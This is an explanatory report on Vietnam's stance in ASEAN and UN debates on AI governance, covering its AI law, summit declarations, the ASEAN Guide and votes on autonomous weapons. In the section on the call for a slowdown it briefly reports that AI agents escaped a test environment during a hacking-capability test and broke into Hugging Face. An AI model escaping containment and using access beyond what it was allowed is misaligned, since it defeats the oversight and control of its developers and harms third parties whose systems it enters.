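# Vietnam's stance in ASEAN and UN debates on AI governance

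## What does Vietnam want from AI rules, and which international AI groups has it joined?

Vietnam is a one-party socialist republic of about 100 million people. It takes part in international debates on governing artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the United Nations and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a bloc of eleven states that decides by consensus. Outside those two bodies, Vietnam has joined a group that supports an AI process begun in 2023 by the G7, a group of rich democracies, but it is not listed in the declarations of any of the four AI summits held between 2023 and 2026.

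### The foreign policy behind the position

Vietnam belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states that was formed to stay out of both Cold War blocs. Its 2019 defence white paper sets out the "four no's": Vietnam does not join military alliances, side with one country against another, let foreign states set up bases or use its territory against others, or use or threaten force. The white paper also leaves Vietnam free to deepen defence ties if circumstances change. The late Communist Party leader Nguyen Phu Trong popularised the term "bamboo diplomacy" for the country's wider foreign policy, comparing it to bamboo's firm roots, solid trunk and flexible branches. In practice, Vietnam is firm about its independence and territory and deals with all sides. The United States, China, Russia and India all hold its highest diplomatic rank, the "comprehensive strategic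 partnership".

The four no's concern armies and bases, so they don't forbid signing a declaration on AI. The policy does favour a forum where every state has a seat and no inner group decides who gets in. In October 2026 Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN in New York, listed sovereign equality and non-interference in internal affairs among the principles that states must apply consistently, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam pledges to advance rule of law at home* (2026). At a meeting between ASEAN and the UN's Latin American and Caribbean group, Vietnam asked for outcomes that reflect the interests of all member states, particularly developing countries, as VOV's *Vietnam highlights role in advancing multilateralism at ASEAN–GRULAC meeting* reported. Neither remark was specifically about AI, but Vietnamese diplomats apply the same principles to it.

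Several offices speak for Vietnam on AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology writes the domestic rules and does most of the public speaking on technology. It shared that work with the Ministry of Information and Communications until early 2025, when the government merged that ministry into it. The Foreign Ministry runs the embassies and the UN missions. The New York mission handles General Assembly resolutions, and the Geneva mission handles the talks on autonomous weapons. Vietnam's ambassador in Paris, Trinh Duc Hai, also deals with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market democracies that wrote the first intergovernmental AI standard.

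### The AI law of December 2025

Much of what officials say abroad repeats the Law on Artificial Intelligence, which the National Assembly adopted on 10 December 2025 and which took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk and sets separate duties for developers, providers and deployers, according to *Vietnam's multi-layered AI development framework* (2026) by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. Providers classify their own systems before deployment and notify the science ministry of anything above low risk. Some high-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, and foreign suppliers of high-risk systems need a contact point in Vietnam. Low-risk systems are scrutinised only when there are signs of harm or illegality. The law does not cover systems used solely for defence, security or cryptography. *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*, published by the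 IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the law a clear case of the "Brussels effect", the influence of European Union law on legislators elsewhere. A decree with the detailed rules took effect on 1 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning data protection regulation* (2026).

### The reply to the call for a slowdown

Vietnamese officials repeatedly call for AI rules that put people at the centre, are proportionate to risk, respect sovereignty, and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The first two ideas come from the AI law and the science ministry. The last two come up more often in diplomats' speeches.

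The ministry gave its most direct statement on 30 September 2026, in reply to reporters who asked for its view on calls to slow AI development. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents escaped the test environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share their work. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to "slow the pace" of model improvement so that companies could secure their models and outside evaluators could certify the safeguards. He said he did not mean halting training. On 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed working with "like-minded partners" such as Canada and the United Kingdom on evaluation, verification and early warning. The ministry's research body, the National Institute for Digital Technologies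 and Digital Transformation (NIDiT), wrote the reply to reporters, which appeared in Việt Nam News' *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026).

The institute accepted that advanced AI systems "present significant new risks" and that governance has to grow with those risks. It also accepted human control as a legal duty, pointing out that under the AI law, people must keep the power to oversee a system and intervene in its decisions, and "legal liability does not shift to the machine".

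The institute wrote that one incident does not prove that AI in general has escaped human control. It did not take up the idea of a slower pace. The "common thread" it found in the messages from the companies and Brussels was that the world should keep using the technology while strengthening safety. It said Vietnam was already doing this through its law and a national ethics framework.

That is a generous reading of Amodei, who had asked for a slower pace. It lets Vietnam agree with everybody without committing to slow down, which makes sense for a country that has no frontier laboratory to restrain and whose law treats AI as a key driver of growth. The weak point is the appeal to liability. Rules on who is responsible for a harmful decision matter a good deal once a system is in use in Vietnam, but they would do little about an American company's internal test going wrong, which was the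 incident the institute mentioned in its reply.

### What the official lists show

The groups and declarations differ in how countries join them. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), founded in 2020 and combined with the OECD's AI work in 2024, has 46 member countries and the European Union. A government applies, and the existing members decide by consensus. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists the conditions: adherence to the OECD's AI principles, a proactive role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights", the capacity to nominate experts, and dues of 20,000 euros a year. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, according to the OECD.

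The principles themselves are easier to join. OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which sets them out, is non-binding and invites other countries to adhere. It asks governments, among other things, to promote respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Eight non-members of the OECD had adhered by December 2023, according to an OECD report to ministers (2024). Singapore was the only one from ASEAN. The list has almost certainly grown since, because Saudi Arabia was not among the eight but gained GPAI membership in 2026, which requires adherence.

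The only international AI group Vietnam has joined is the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. The G7 started the Hiroshima process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Friends Group, formed in May 2024, is made up of countries that support "the spirit" of this work, and it has no mandatory requirements for members. Vietnam joined on 2 December 2024, according to *News & Updates* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

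| Group or declaration | Vietnam | Singapore | Indonesia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI | No; no record found of an application | Yes | No | No |
| OECD AI Principles (adherents at December 2023) | No; no record found of later adherence | Yes | No | No |
| Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group | Yes, since December 2024 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Not on the October 2025 list |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No; probably not invited | Yes | Yes | Yes |
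| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | No; probably not invited | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | No; probably not invited | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No; attended but did not sign | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No; no record found of a delegation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Vietnam was not among the 27 foreign governments on the UK government's list of confirmed attendees for the November 2023 Bletchley summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Nor is it among the 28 countries named, along with the European Union, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The summit was small by design. The UK government promised "a small number of countries" in *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, spoke of about 100 attendees in total, including ministers,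 company heads and academics (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, 2023). It is fairly safe to infer that Vietnam was not invited, although Britain published only the names of those attending, not of those it had invited.

The AI Seoul Summit invited mostly the same countries as the Bletchley summit. Of the 27 countries in its *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 25 had signed the Bletchley text. The other two were Mexico and New Zealand, which was on Britain's attendance list for Bletchley. The leaders' declaration of the day before included only ten countries and the European Union, and Singapore was the only ASEAN state among them, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

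Bui Hoang Phuong, then deputy minister of information and communications, led Vietnam's delegation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which had participants from over 100 countries. Vietnam also had its own exhibition booth. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam reaffirms commitment to AI development cooperation* described the signing of the summit's declaration as a significant outcome, but did not say that Vietnam had signed. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a list of signatories with 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. It includes Cambodia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but not Vietnam, the Philippines, the United Kingdom or the United States.

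The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 had even wider support. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsing it. They include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, so signing can hardly have counted as taking sides. Five ASEAN states endorsed it (Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Singapore), while the other six, including Vietnam, did not. Not signing was fairly common elsewhere too, as about 118 countries took part in the summit, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*.

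### Why Vietnam is missing

Vietnam did not join at Bletchley, and probably Seoul, because it wasn't invited. It is unclear why Britain chose Indonesia and the Philippines over Vietnam, which had had a national AI strategy since 2021. The lack of an invitation can't explain Paris, which Vietnam attended. New Delhi is less clear, but India had not overlooked Vietnam. An Indian official briefed a joint conference on the coming summit, in a panel that the organisers billed as a pre-summit event, according to the Embassy of India in Hanoi's *Conference on ‘Opportunities and Efforts of India and Vietnam in Digital Transformation’*. Nor can it explain Vietnam's absence from GPAI and the OECD principles, which don't use invitation lists.

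Limited staff is a harder explanation to test, but it would fit Vietnam's record in the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. The group had grown to 66 countries and regions by March 2026, and under its action plan for the year, Singapore and Thailand lead projects but Vietnam leads none (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group 2026). One of Singapore's projects compares the Hiroshima code with an expanded version of the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, so some of this work may reach Vietnam through ASEAN anyway. Timing may have mattered too, because the ministry that went to Paris ceased to exist less than three weeks after the summit, and the New Delhi summit fell in the week of Tet, the Lunar New Year, when Vietnamese government offices close. But signing a non-binding text takes very little staff, and Cambodia, with a much smaller economy, signed in both cities. An ambassador could have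 signed for Vietnam. Even in the week of Tet and the New Delhi summit, Ambassador Hai attended a ministerial meeting in Paris where the International Energy Agency announced Vietnam's entry as an association country (IEA 2026).

The argument that Vietnam is deliberately keeping its distance rests mostly on the wording of the OECD texts. A one-party state that puts non-interference near the top of its principles has reason to hesitate over "democratic values", and over an application in which other governments judge its human rights record. This may well be part of why Vietnam is outside GPAI. It is weaker as a general explanation, because Vietnam joined the Friends Group, which supports the G7's Hiroshima principles, and those also invoke democracy and human rights. The difference may be that Friends Group members face no such review.

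Vietnam also works with the OECD. A national contact point added a Vietnamese entry to the organisation's AI policy database in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Viet Nam AI Day* (2025). Ambassador Trinh Duc Hai spoke about AI at OECD regional talks in June 2026, according to The World and Vietnam Report's *Ambassador Trinh Duc Hai attends regional dialogues*. Vietnam is willing to join small groups too. Also in June 2026, it became one of 23 founding members of a UN Group of Friends against technology-facilitated human trafficking, as VGP's *Viet Nam becomes founding member of Group of Friends* (2026) reported.

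A wish to keep its distance from India is the least convincing explanation. Less than three months after the summit, Vietnam's top leader, To Lam, made a state visit to New Delhi and gave the keynote at an innovation forum run by the two countries' technology ministries, according to *Vietnam–India Innovation Forum held in New Delhi* (Khanh Chi, 2026). The summit text also seems to suit Vietnam, since it is voluntary, promises respect for national sovereignty, and has wider and cheaper access to AI resources as its first theme. No Vietnamese official appears to have objected to it in public. Low priority or slow clearance between ministries is a likelier explanation, perhaps for Paris as well, though the evidence is circumstantial.

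Vietnam's neighbours have made clearer choices. Singapore has joined everything in the table. Indonesia signs summit texts readily and is also a founding member of the Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Five ASEAN states joined that organization in July 2026, but Vietnam did not, according to *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026). The Philippines skipped the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi one a year later, so a single absence need not reflect a settled policy. When Vietnam joins selective bodies, it tends to do so without taking on the obligations of full membership. It is a "friend" of the Hiroshima process, an "association country" at the energy agency, and a "partner" of the BRICS group of emerging economies, where Indonesia is a full member. The summit declarations would have committed it to even less, which is why its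 absence from both the Paris and New Delhi texts remains hard to explain as policy.

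## What part has Vietnam played in ASEAN's work on AI?

Vietnam has agreed to all of ASEAN's main texts on AI since 2024, and it chaired the meeting that adopted one of them. There is much less evidence that it shaped their content. ASEAN decides by consensus, so a member's agreement shows only that it found the text acceptable.

Nearly everything ASEAN has adopted on AI is voluntary. The ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN) approves most of it at an annual session, after preparatory work by senior officials from the same ministries. A Working Group on AI Governance supports those officials and works with industry and partners such as Japan. Singapore chairs the group, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website.

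### The ASEAN Guide of February 2024

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in Singapore on 2 February 2024 (US-ASEAN Business Council, *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*). The guide is mainly for organisations that build or use "traditional" AI, meaning systems that classify, predict or recommend rather than generate content (ASEAN, 2024). It does not cover military uses. Its seven principles are transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability.

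In practice, the Guide centres on a risk assessment. An organisation first decides who is responsible for AI, for instance by setting up an ethics board, though small companies can skip this. It then rates each system by how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. If the risk is high, a person should make the decision and the system should only advise, as when a doctor uses AI to help with a diagnosis. Medium-risk systems need either a person making the decisions or a supervisor who can step in. Minimal-risk systems, such as those that recommend products on a shopping site, can run with little human involvement. The organisation also checks its data for bias, tests the system before using it, and tells people when they are dealing with AI.

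None of this is binding. The Guide "does not replace or supersede any existing or upcoming laws" and only encourages national authorities to refer to it when making policy.

According to *From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024), ASEAN sought views on the draft Guide from all its member states, partner governments and industry. Vietnam therefore had a chance to comment, but the public record shows only that it endorsed the result. Singapore's influence is much easier to see. The Guide's risk assessment template draws on one from Singapore's data protection regulator, and of the six worked examples, two come from the Singapore government and none from Vietnam.

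### Vietnam's own nine principles

The US-ASEAN Business Council expected the Guide's effect to depend on how closely member states used it in their national policies. Vietnam provided an early test on 11 June 2024, when its Ministry of Science and Technology issued Decision 1290, a set of voluntary principles for developing AI responsibly. The ministry's *Hướng dẫn một số nguyên tắc về nghiên cứu, phát triển* (2024) contains the full text in Vietnamese, and Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam* summarises it in English.

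| ASEAN Guide, February 2024 | Decision 1290, June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency, mainly for systems that can affect life, privacy or property |
| Fairness and equity | No separate principle; bias comes under human rights and dignity |
| Security and safety | Two principles, safety and security |
| Human-centricity | A general aim in the introduction; user support overlaps with it |
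| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, with little on data governance |
| Accountability and integrity | Accountability, mostly as a duty to inform and listen to users |
| Robustness and reliability | No separate principle; partly under security |
| No separate principle; human control comes under the risk assessment | Controllability |
| No separate principle | Cooperation and innovation |

The two lists share many principles, as would almost any two lists of AI principles from those years. Decision 1290 addresses developers and suppliers, while the Guide also covers organisations, such as banks, that deploy systems built by others. The decision never mentions ASEAN and has no risk levels, which are the most distinctive part of the Guide.

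Vietnam's nine headings closely match, in the same order, the nine principles in draft guidelines for AI developers that Japan's communications ministry published for international discussion in 2017: collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. Vietnam's science ministry most likely started from the Japanese draft, in which case the ASEAN Guide had little influence on the decision.

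Vietnam added its own content under human rights and dignity, where developers should make sure that AI does not violate social ethics. The examples of Vietnamese values include patriotism, solidarity and discipline. The country's later national ethics framework also calls for AI systems that fit Vietnamese social norms and cultural identity, according to the Supreme People's Procuracy's *Thông tư ban hành Khung đạo đức trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

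### A binding law in a voluntary bloc

Vietnam's AI law of December 2025 went well beyond voluntary principles. It doesn't conflict with the Guide, which leaves room for national laws. Both have three levels of risk, but under the Guide, the level a company assigns to its system determines how closely people supervise it, while under the Vietnamese law it brings legal duties. The shared use of three levels is weak evidence that the Guide influenced the law, because Vietnam may have been following EU rules instead (the "Brussels effect").

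The harder, practical problem is that the Guide has no procedure for one member to accept another's checks, although one of its purposes is to make AI rules work together across the region. A company that sells the same high-risk system in several ASEAN countries has to meet Vietnam's requirements separately, even if it has followed the Guide carefully. If other members pass their own laws, such differences could multiply without anyone breaching an ASEAN text.

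### Generative AI and the safety network

In January 2025, ASEAN's digital ministers approved an Expanded Guide on generative AI and a Responsible AI Roadmap, according to Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn's *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (Kao, 2025). The guide is more for policymakers than for companies. It covers six risks, including disinformation, deepfakes and copyright breaches, and makes recommendations in nine areas, including incident reporting, testing, and ways to show whether content is AI-made. ASEAN left the risks from highly advanced models "for future consideration", on the grounds that such models were not yet widespread in the region.

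This is the first of the texts with a visible Vietnamese contribution. One of its four case studies is PhoGPT, a Vietnamese-language model from the company VinAI. The others cover Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a Thai language model and the consulting firm Accenture. The PhoGPT case study shows that Vietnam had a relevant project to offer, but it is little evidence of what the government wanted from the recommendations.

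Malaysia led the next step, the creation of a regional body for AI safety. Its digital ministry led a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*. ASEAN's leaders, meeting in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, adopted the declaration that set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network. The network is voluntary. It is meant to pool expertise, guide policy and promote good practice in support of the senior officials and the working group, as CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reported. Its secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN AI Safety Network to be based in Malaysia*. Vietnam was one of the states that adopted the declaration, and it has no known leading role in the network.

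### The Hanoi meeting of January 2026

Vietnam was more prominent at the sixth ADGMIN, which it hosted in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026. *The 6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting* (Bich Viet, 2026), published in the Vietnamese science ministry's journal, presented this as a sign of the country's growing role in ASEAN's strategic thinking on digital policy. That is a bit generous, since countries host in alphabetical order, with Singapore in 2024, Thailand in 2025, Vietnam in 2026 and then back to Brunei in 2027. Still, Vietnam's science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, chaired the meeting, which ended with a declaration named after Hanoi.

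ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) has ten points, on subjects ranging from submarine cables to online scams. In the eighth, which is devoted to AI, the ministers agree to deepen cooperation by "advancing policy harmonisation and strengthening collective safety efforts", led by the working group and supported by bodies such as the AI Safety Network. They also agree to share good practice on AI infrastructure, explore practical uses, and set up sandboxes, which let companies try out new products under supervision and often under lighter rules. They hope this will strengthen ASEAN's "collective voice in global AI governance".

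The point gives no deadlines, budget or lead country, and it doesn't specify which policies the members will harmonise or to what standard. This matters for Vietnam, which had passed its AI law only five weeks earlier. Harmonisation could mean that its neighbours adopt similar laws, that Vietnam loosens its own, or just that officials exchange information more often. The ministers also didn't say what they wanted to use their collective voice for. The declaration does not mention the ASEAN Guide, although ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026) from the same meeting does.

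Pham Minh Chinh, then prime minister, had opened the meeting the day before the ministers adopted the declaration. Several of his requests match it:

- He called for sandboxes for new technologies and business models that members could then scale up across the region, according to VOV's *Vietnam committed to being an active member in ASEAN digital cooperation* (2026). The eighth point includes sandboxes, but for "regional challenges" rather than business growth.
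- He wanted ASEAN to put the AI Safety Network into operation, and the declaration gives it a supporting role.
- He also asked for effective implementation of the ASEAN Guide, as VGP's *ASEAN needs to develop humane digital ecosystem* (2026) reported. This has no direct counterpart in the declaration.

The declaration also covers only some of Chinh's wider proposals. It includes satellites and data centres, but not the regional power grid he wanted to support them, according to Hanoi Times' *Prime Minister sets vision for a human ASEAN digital future* (2026).

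The overlap doesn't prove that Vietnam wrote these parts of the declaration. Officials usually negotiate such texts before the ministers arrive, so Chinh may have been promoting what they had already agreed. Vietnam is more likely to have supplied the wording in the preamble, which calls AI "a new form of essential infrastructure". Hung also described AI as a core part of national and regional infrastructure when he opened the meeting, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam to remain responsible, active member of ASEAN digital cooperation* (2026). But the similar language doesn't establish who proposed the wording.

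At the Hanoi meeting, ASEAN and Japan also produced a more detailed AI text, the *Joint Statement on Promoting Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, the ministers promise to work together on AI testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods. They support "meaningful human oversight" throughout the life of an AI system, and cooperation on legal frameworks among ASEAN members, including risk-based approaches. They also plan to map the Hiroshima code of conduct against the Expanded Guide.

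In the statement, the ministers agreed to "explore potential engagement" between ASEAN members and both GPAI and the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. Vietnam already belongs to the Friends Group but not to GPAI, so only the part about GPAI would be new for it. But agreeing to explore engagement is not the same as applying to join, and Vietnam agreed as one of eleven ASEAN members.

### Since January 2026

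Some work connected with the Hanoi texts is under way. The ministers endorsed 17 digital projects for 2026, but their joint statement does not list them or specify how many concern AI. They also endorsed a work plan with the World Bank that includes cooperation with the working group and the AI Safety Network. The work also includes Singapore's Friends Group project on the Hiroshima code and the Expanded Guide.

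The network was due to launch in 2026, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025). In July, ASEAN's secretary-general called the declaration that founded it "a crucial step", in ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026). It is unclear whether the network is fully operating, or whether any sandbox has opened as a result of the Hanoi declaration. The digital ministers next meet in Brunei in January 2027.

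Vietnam has continued to call for a stronger ASEAN voice. At a forum in Hanoi in June 2026, Chinh's successor, Le Minh Hung, said that ASEAN should help shape emerging rules and standards instead of just adapting to them. His speech, *ASEAN Towards the Future* (2026), made no specific proposal on AI.

### Is voluntary guidance enough?

Ngo Di Lan, a Vietnamese researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, made one of the clearer calls for something stronger than the ASEAN Guide. In *Beyond the Guide*, published by Fulcrum in 2024, Ngo welcomed the Guide but argued that it might not be enough on its own. Ngo wanted members to start discussing a binding treaty or code of conduct for high-risk AI, above all for autonomous weapons. The Guide leaves out military AI, which ASEAN's defence ministers have taken up separately. The academy belongs to the Foreign Ministry, but the article presents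 the proposal as Ngo's own analysis rather than Vietnamese policy.

Fong made the opposing case the same year. Fong thought a more ambitious scheme "would miss the mark" because ASEAN has no central legislature and its members have very different digital and regulatory capacities. In mid-2024, Brunei and Laos had no AI governance policy and had not mentioned the subject in related plans. Vietnam, Cambodia, Myanmar and the Philippines had mentioned it in their plans but had no specific policy. Compliance also costs small firms more per head than large ones. Fong accepted that a voluntary approach could be ineffective.

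Vietnam's experience slightly weakens the argument from capacity. It went from that middle group to a binding law in about 18 months, so a country doesn't need Singapore's resources to legislate. Brunei or Laos still might not be able to do the same. Enforcing the law is harder than passing it, and Vietnam has had little time to show that it can.

Limited capacity is also a stronger argument against a full regional AI law than against a narrower arrangement. All ASEAN members already share information on cyberattacks through a joint platform, according to the Hanoi meeting's joint statement. They could probably do something similar for serious AI incidents, since the Expanded Guide recommends incident reporting. It is less clear whether they would accept a legal duty to report.

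The Vietnamese government has not taken up Ngo's idea in its main ASEAN speeches on AI. At the ASEAN Law Forum in Hanoi in August 2026, Deputy Justice Minister Nguyen Thanh Tinh said that AI should rest on the rule of law, transparency and accountability, and that countries needed flexible, risk-based laws. For the region, he recommended policy dialogue, legal training, shared experience and cooperation between institutions (Viet Nam News, *Việt Nam calls for AI development grounded in rule of law, transparency*, 2026). Experts at the forum agreed that no single model of AI governance suits every country. Vietnam has chosen binding rules at home, but it asks ASEAN for help in narrowing the gaps between members. The Philippines was more ambitious in 2024, when it expressed interest in proposing a regional regulatory framework as ASEAN chair in 2026.

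## How has Vietnam voted and spoken on AI and autonomous weapons at the United Nations?

Vietnam has mostly sided with large majorities on AI at the UN. It accepted the General Assembly's three main resolutions on civilian AI, which passed without a vote, and it voted for the first three on autonomous weapons. It has said much less in its own name, and it doesn't appear to have called individually for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, as the Non-Aligned Movement has. It is also still not a party to the convention under which states discuss these weapons in Geneva.

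### Civilian AI

All 193 UN members have a vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are recommendations rather than law. The Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, 78/265, in March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 states co-sponsored the resolution. It encourages safe and trustworthy AI, respect for human rights, and help for countries that lack the technology. Resolution 78/311, which China led and more than 140 states co-sponsored, followed in July 2024 and deals mainly with building skills and access in developing countries.

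In August 2025, resolution 79/325 set up two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report once a year on what is known about the technology. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments and other interested groups. Neither can make rules, and both cover only non-military AI.

Because the Assembly adopted all three resolutions without a vote, Vietnam's acceptance shows only that it didn't object. It is unclear whether Vietnam co-sponsored either 2024 resolution. Co-sponsorship would have been a stronger sign of support, but it would not show which resolution Vietnam preferred, since the United States and China each backed the other's.

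The appointment of the panel in February 2026 was a better test, because the United States opposed it and the Assembly held a recorded vote. The result was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Vietnam's vote is unconfirmed, and a yes can't safely be assumed because more than 70 states took no part. It is also unclear whether Vietnam made a national statement at the first meeting of the Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026.

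### The votes on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human input. The General Assembly has voted on resolutions about them every year since 2023. Each draft goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state. The full Assembly then votes again, so each resolution has two sets of totals. The table gives the full Assembly's totals for the first three resolutions, in the order yes, no, abstained.

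| Resolution | Total | Vietnam | United States | China | Russia | Rest of ASEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 152–4–11 | Yes | Yes | Abstained | No | None voted no or abstained in committee |
| 79/62 (2024) | 166–3–15 | Yes | Yes | Abstained | No | All yes |
| 80/57 (2025) | 164–6–7 | Yes | No | Abstained | No | Not confirmed for each state |
| Autumn 2026 text | 163 in favour | Probably yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

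The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) is the official roll call for the 2024 votes. For the 2023 committee vote, Computer Weekly listed the states that opposed the text or abstained, and none was an ASEAN member. The General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the 2025 total, and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, gives the 2026 figure. Vietnam was probably one of the 163, given its three earlier votes.

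None of the first three resolutions started treaty negotiations. In 2023, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and in 2024 it arranged informal consultations in New York for 2025. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the 2024 resolution stopped short of negotiations because a small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. In 2025, the Assembly called for the Geneva talks to complete the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations", as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reported after the committee vote.

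Vietnam's yes vote in 2024 reveals little about whether it supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, opposes one or has no position. Every ASEAN member voted yes, and so did states that disagree on the main question of whether to have a treaty. The United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Australia voted yes, although none of them supported negotiating a treaty, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). Austria, Brazil and the Philippines, which do want a treaty, also voted yes.

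The vote shows that Vietnam did not follow Russia, for decades its main arms supplier, or China. According to Automated Decision Research, Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. China wanted to ban only a category of "unacceptable" weapons and warned that broader limits could undermine states' legitimate defence. The 2025 vote is slightly more informative because the United States had moved from yes to no, and Vietnam kept its position with both the United States and Russia opposed. But most other countries also kept theirs, and the text still did not commit any country to a treaty.

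### Military AI and nuclear command

Military AI includes not only autonomous weapons but also software that analyses intelligence, plans supplies or recommends targets to a commander. In December 2024 the General Assembly affirmed in resolution 79/239 that international law applies to military AI, and asked states for their views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution. Vietnam most likely voted yes, though this is unconfirmed. In 2025 the Netherlands introduced a follow-up that proposed three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. It told the First Committee that 63 states had co-sponsored the proposal, according to a United Nations transcript. Vietnam is not known to have been one of them.

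The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Each produced a voluntary text for governments to endorse. It is unclear whether Vietnam endorsed any of them. An endorsement would be stronger evidence of Vietnam's position than another yes vote at the UN, because far fewer states have endorsed the texts. Only about 35 of the roughly 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the text produced there, and the United States and China did not.

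The Assembly was more divided in December 2025 over a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. The fear is that a faulty warning or recommendation from an AI system could push leaders towards a launch when they have only minutes to decide. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution. Vietnam's vote is unconfirmed, but a yes vote would fit its record. It ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2018 and has joined all seven key treaties on weapons of mass destruction, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Viet Nam*.

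Vietnam's ambassador in New York, Do Hung Viet, presided over the 2026 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and lead to disarmament. The previous review, in 2022, had already touched on AI when the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The presidency gives Vietnam some influence over the process, but it is poor evidence of the country's own views on AI, because a president's job is to find wording that all the parties can accept.

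Vietnam's national statements on nuclear weapons are blunter. In September 2026 it expressed concern about growing arsenals and greater reliance on deterrence, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam calls for dialogue among nuclear-armed states to reduce nuclear risk* (2026).

### Has Vietnam asked for a treaty itself?

Ambassador Viet addressed the First Committee on 8 October 2026, about six weeks before a conference in Geneva was due to decide the future of talks on autonomous weapons. He urged the nuclear powers to meet their disarmament obligations under Article VI of the NPT and make substantive progress. He also asked for more multilateral dialogue on AI, cybersecurity and other new technologies, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam calls for stronger dialogue on disarmament, non-proliferation, global arms control* (2026). The article reports no call for a treaty on autonomous weapons,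 which contrasts sharply with his nuclear demands, though a news summary can leave things out.

Vietnam also did not set out its position when the UN asked every member state for views on autonomous weapons in February 2024. The UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) contains the replies that arrived by 25 May, including those from the Philippines and Singapore, but none from Vietnam. Vietnam is also missing from an overview, published that August, that included some late replies. The overview came from Automated Decision Research, a monitoring group tied to Stop Killer Robots. The group counted replies from 49 individual states, so most countries, like Vietnam, did not answer.

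The two neighbours that did reply show what a national position can look like:

- The Philippines wanted a binding instrument, in the form of a new protocol to the Geneva convention. It would ban weapons that cannot operate under meaningful human control.
- Singapore would prohibit weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war and put limits on the rest. It also set out its own national principles for military AI.

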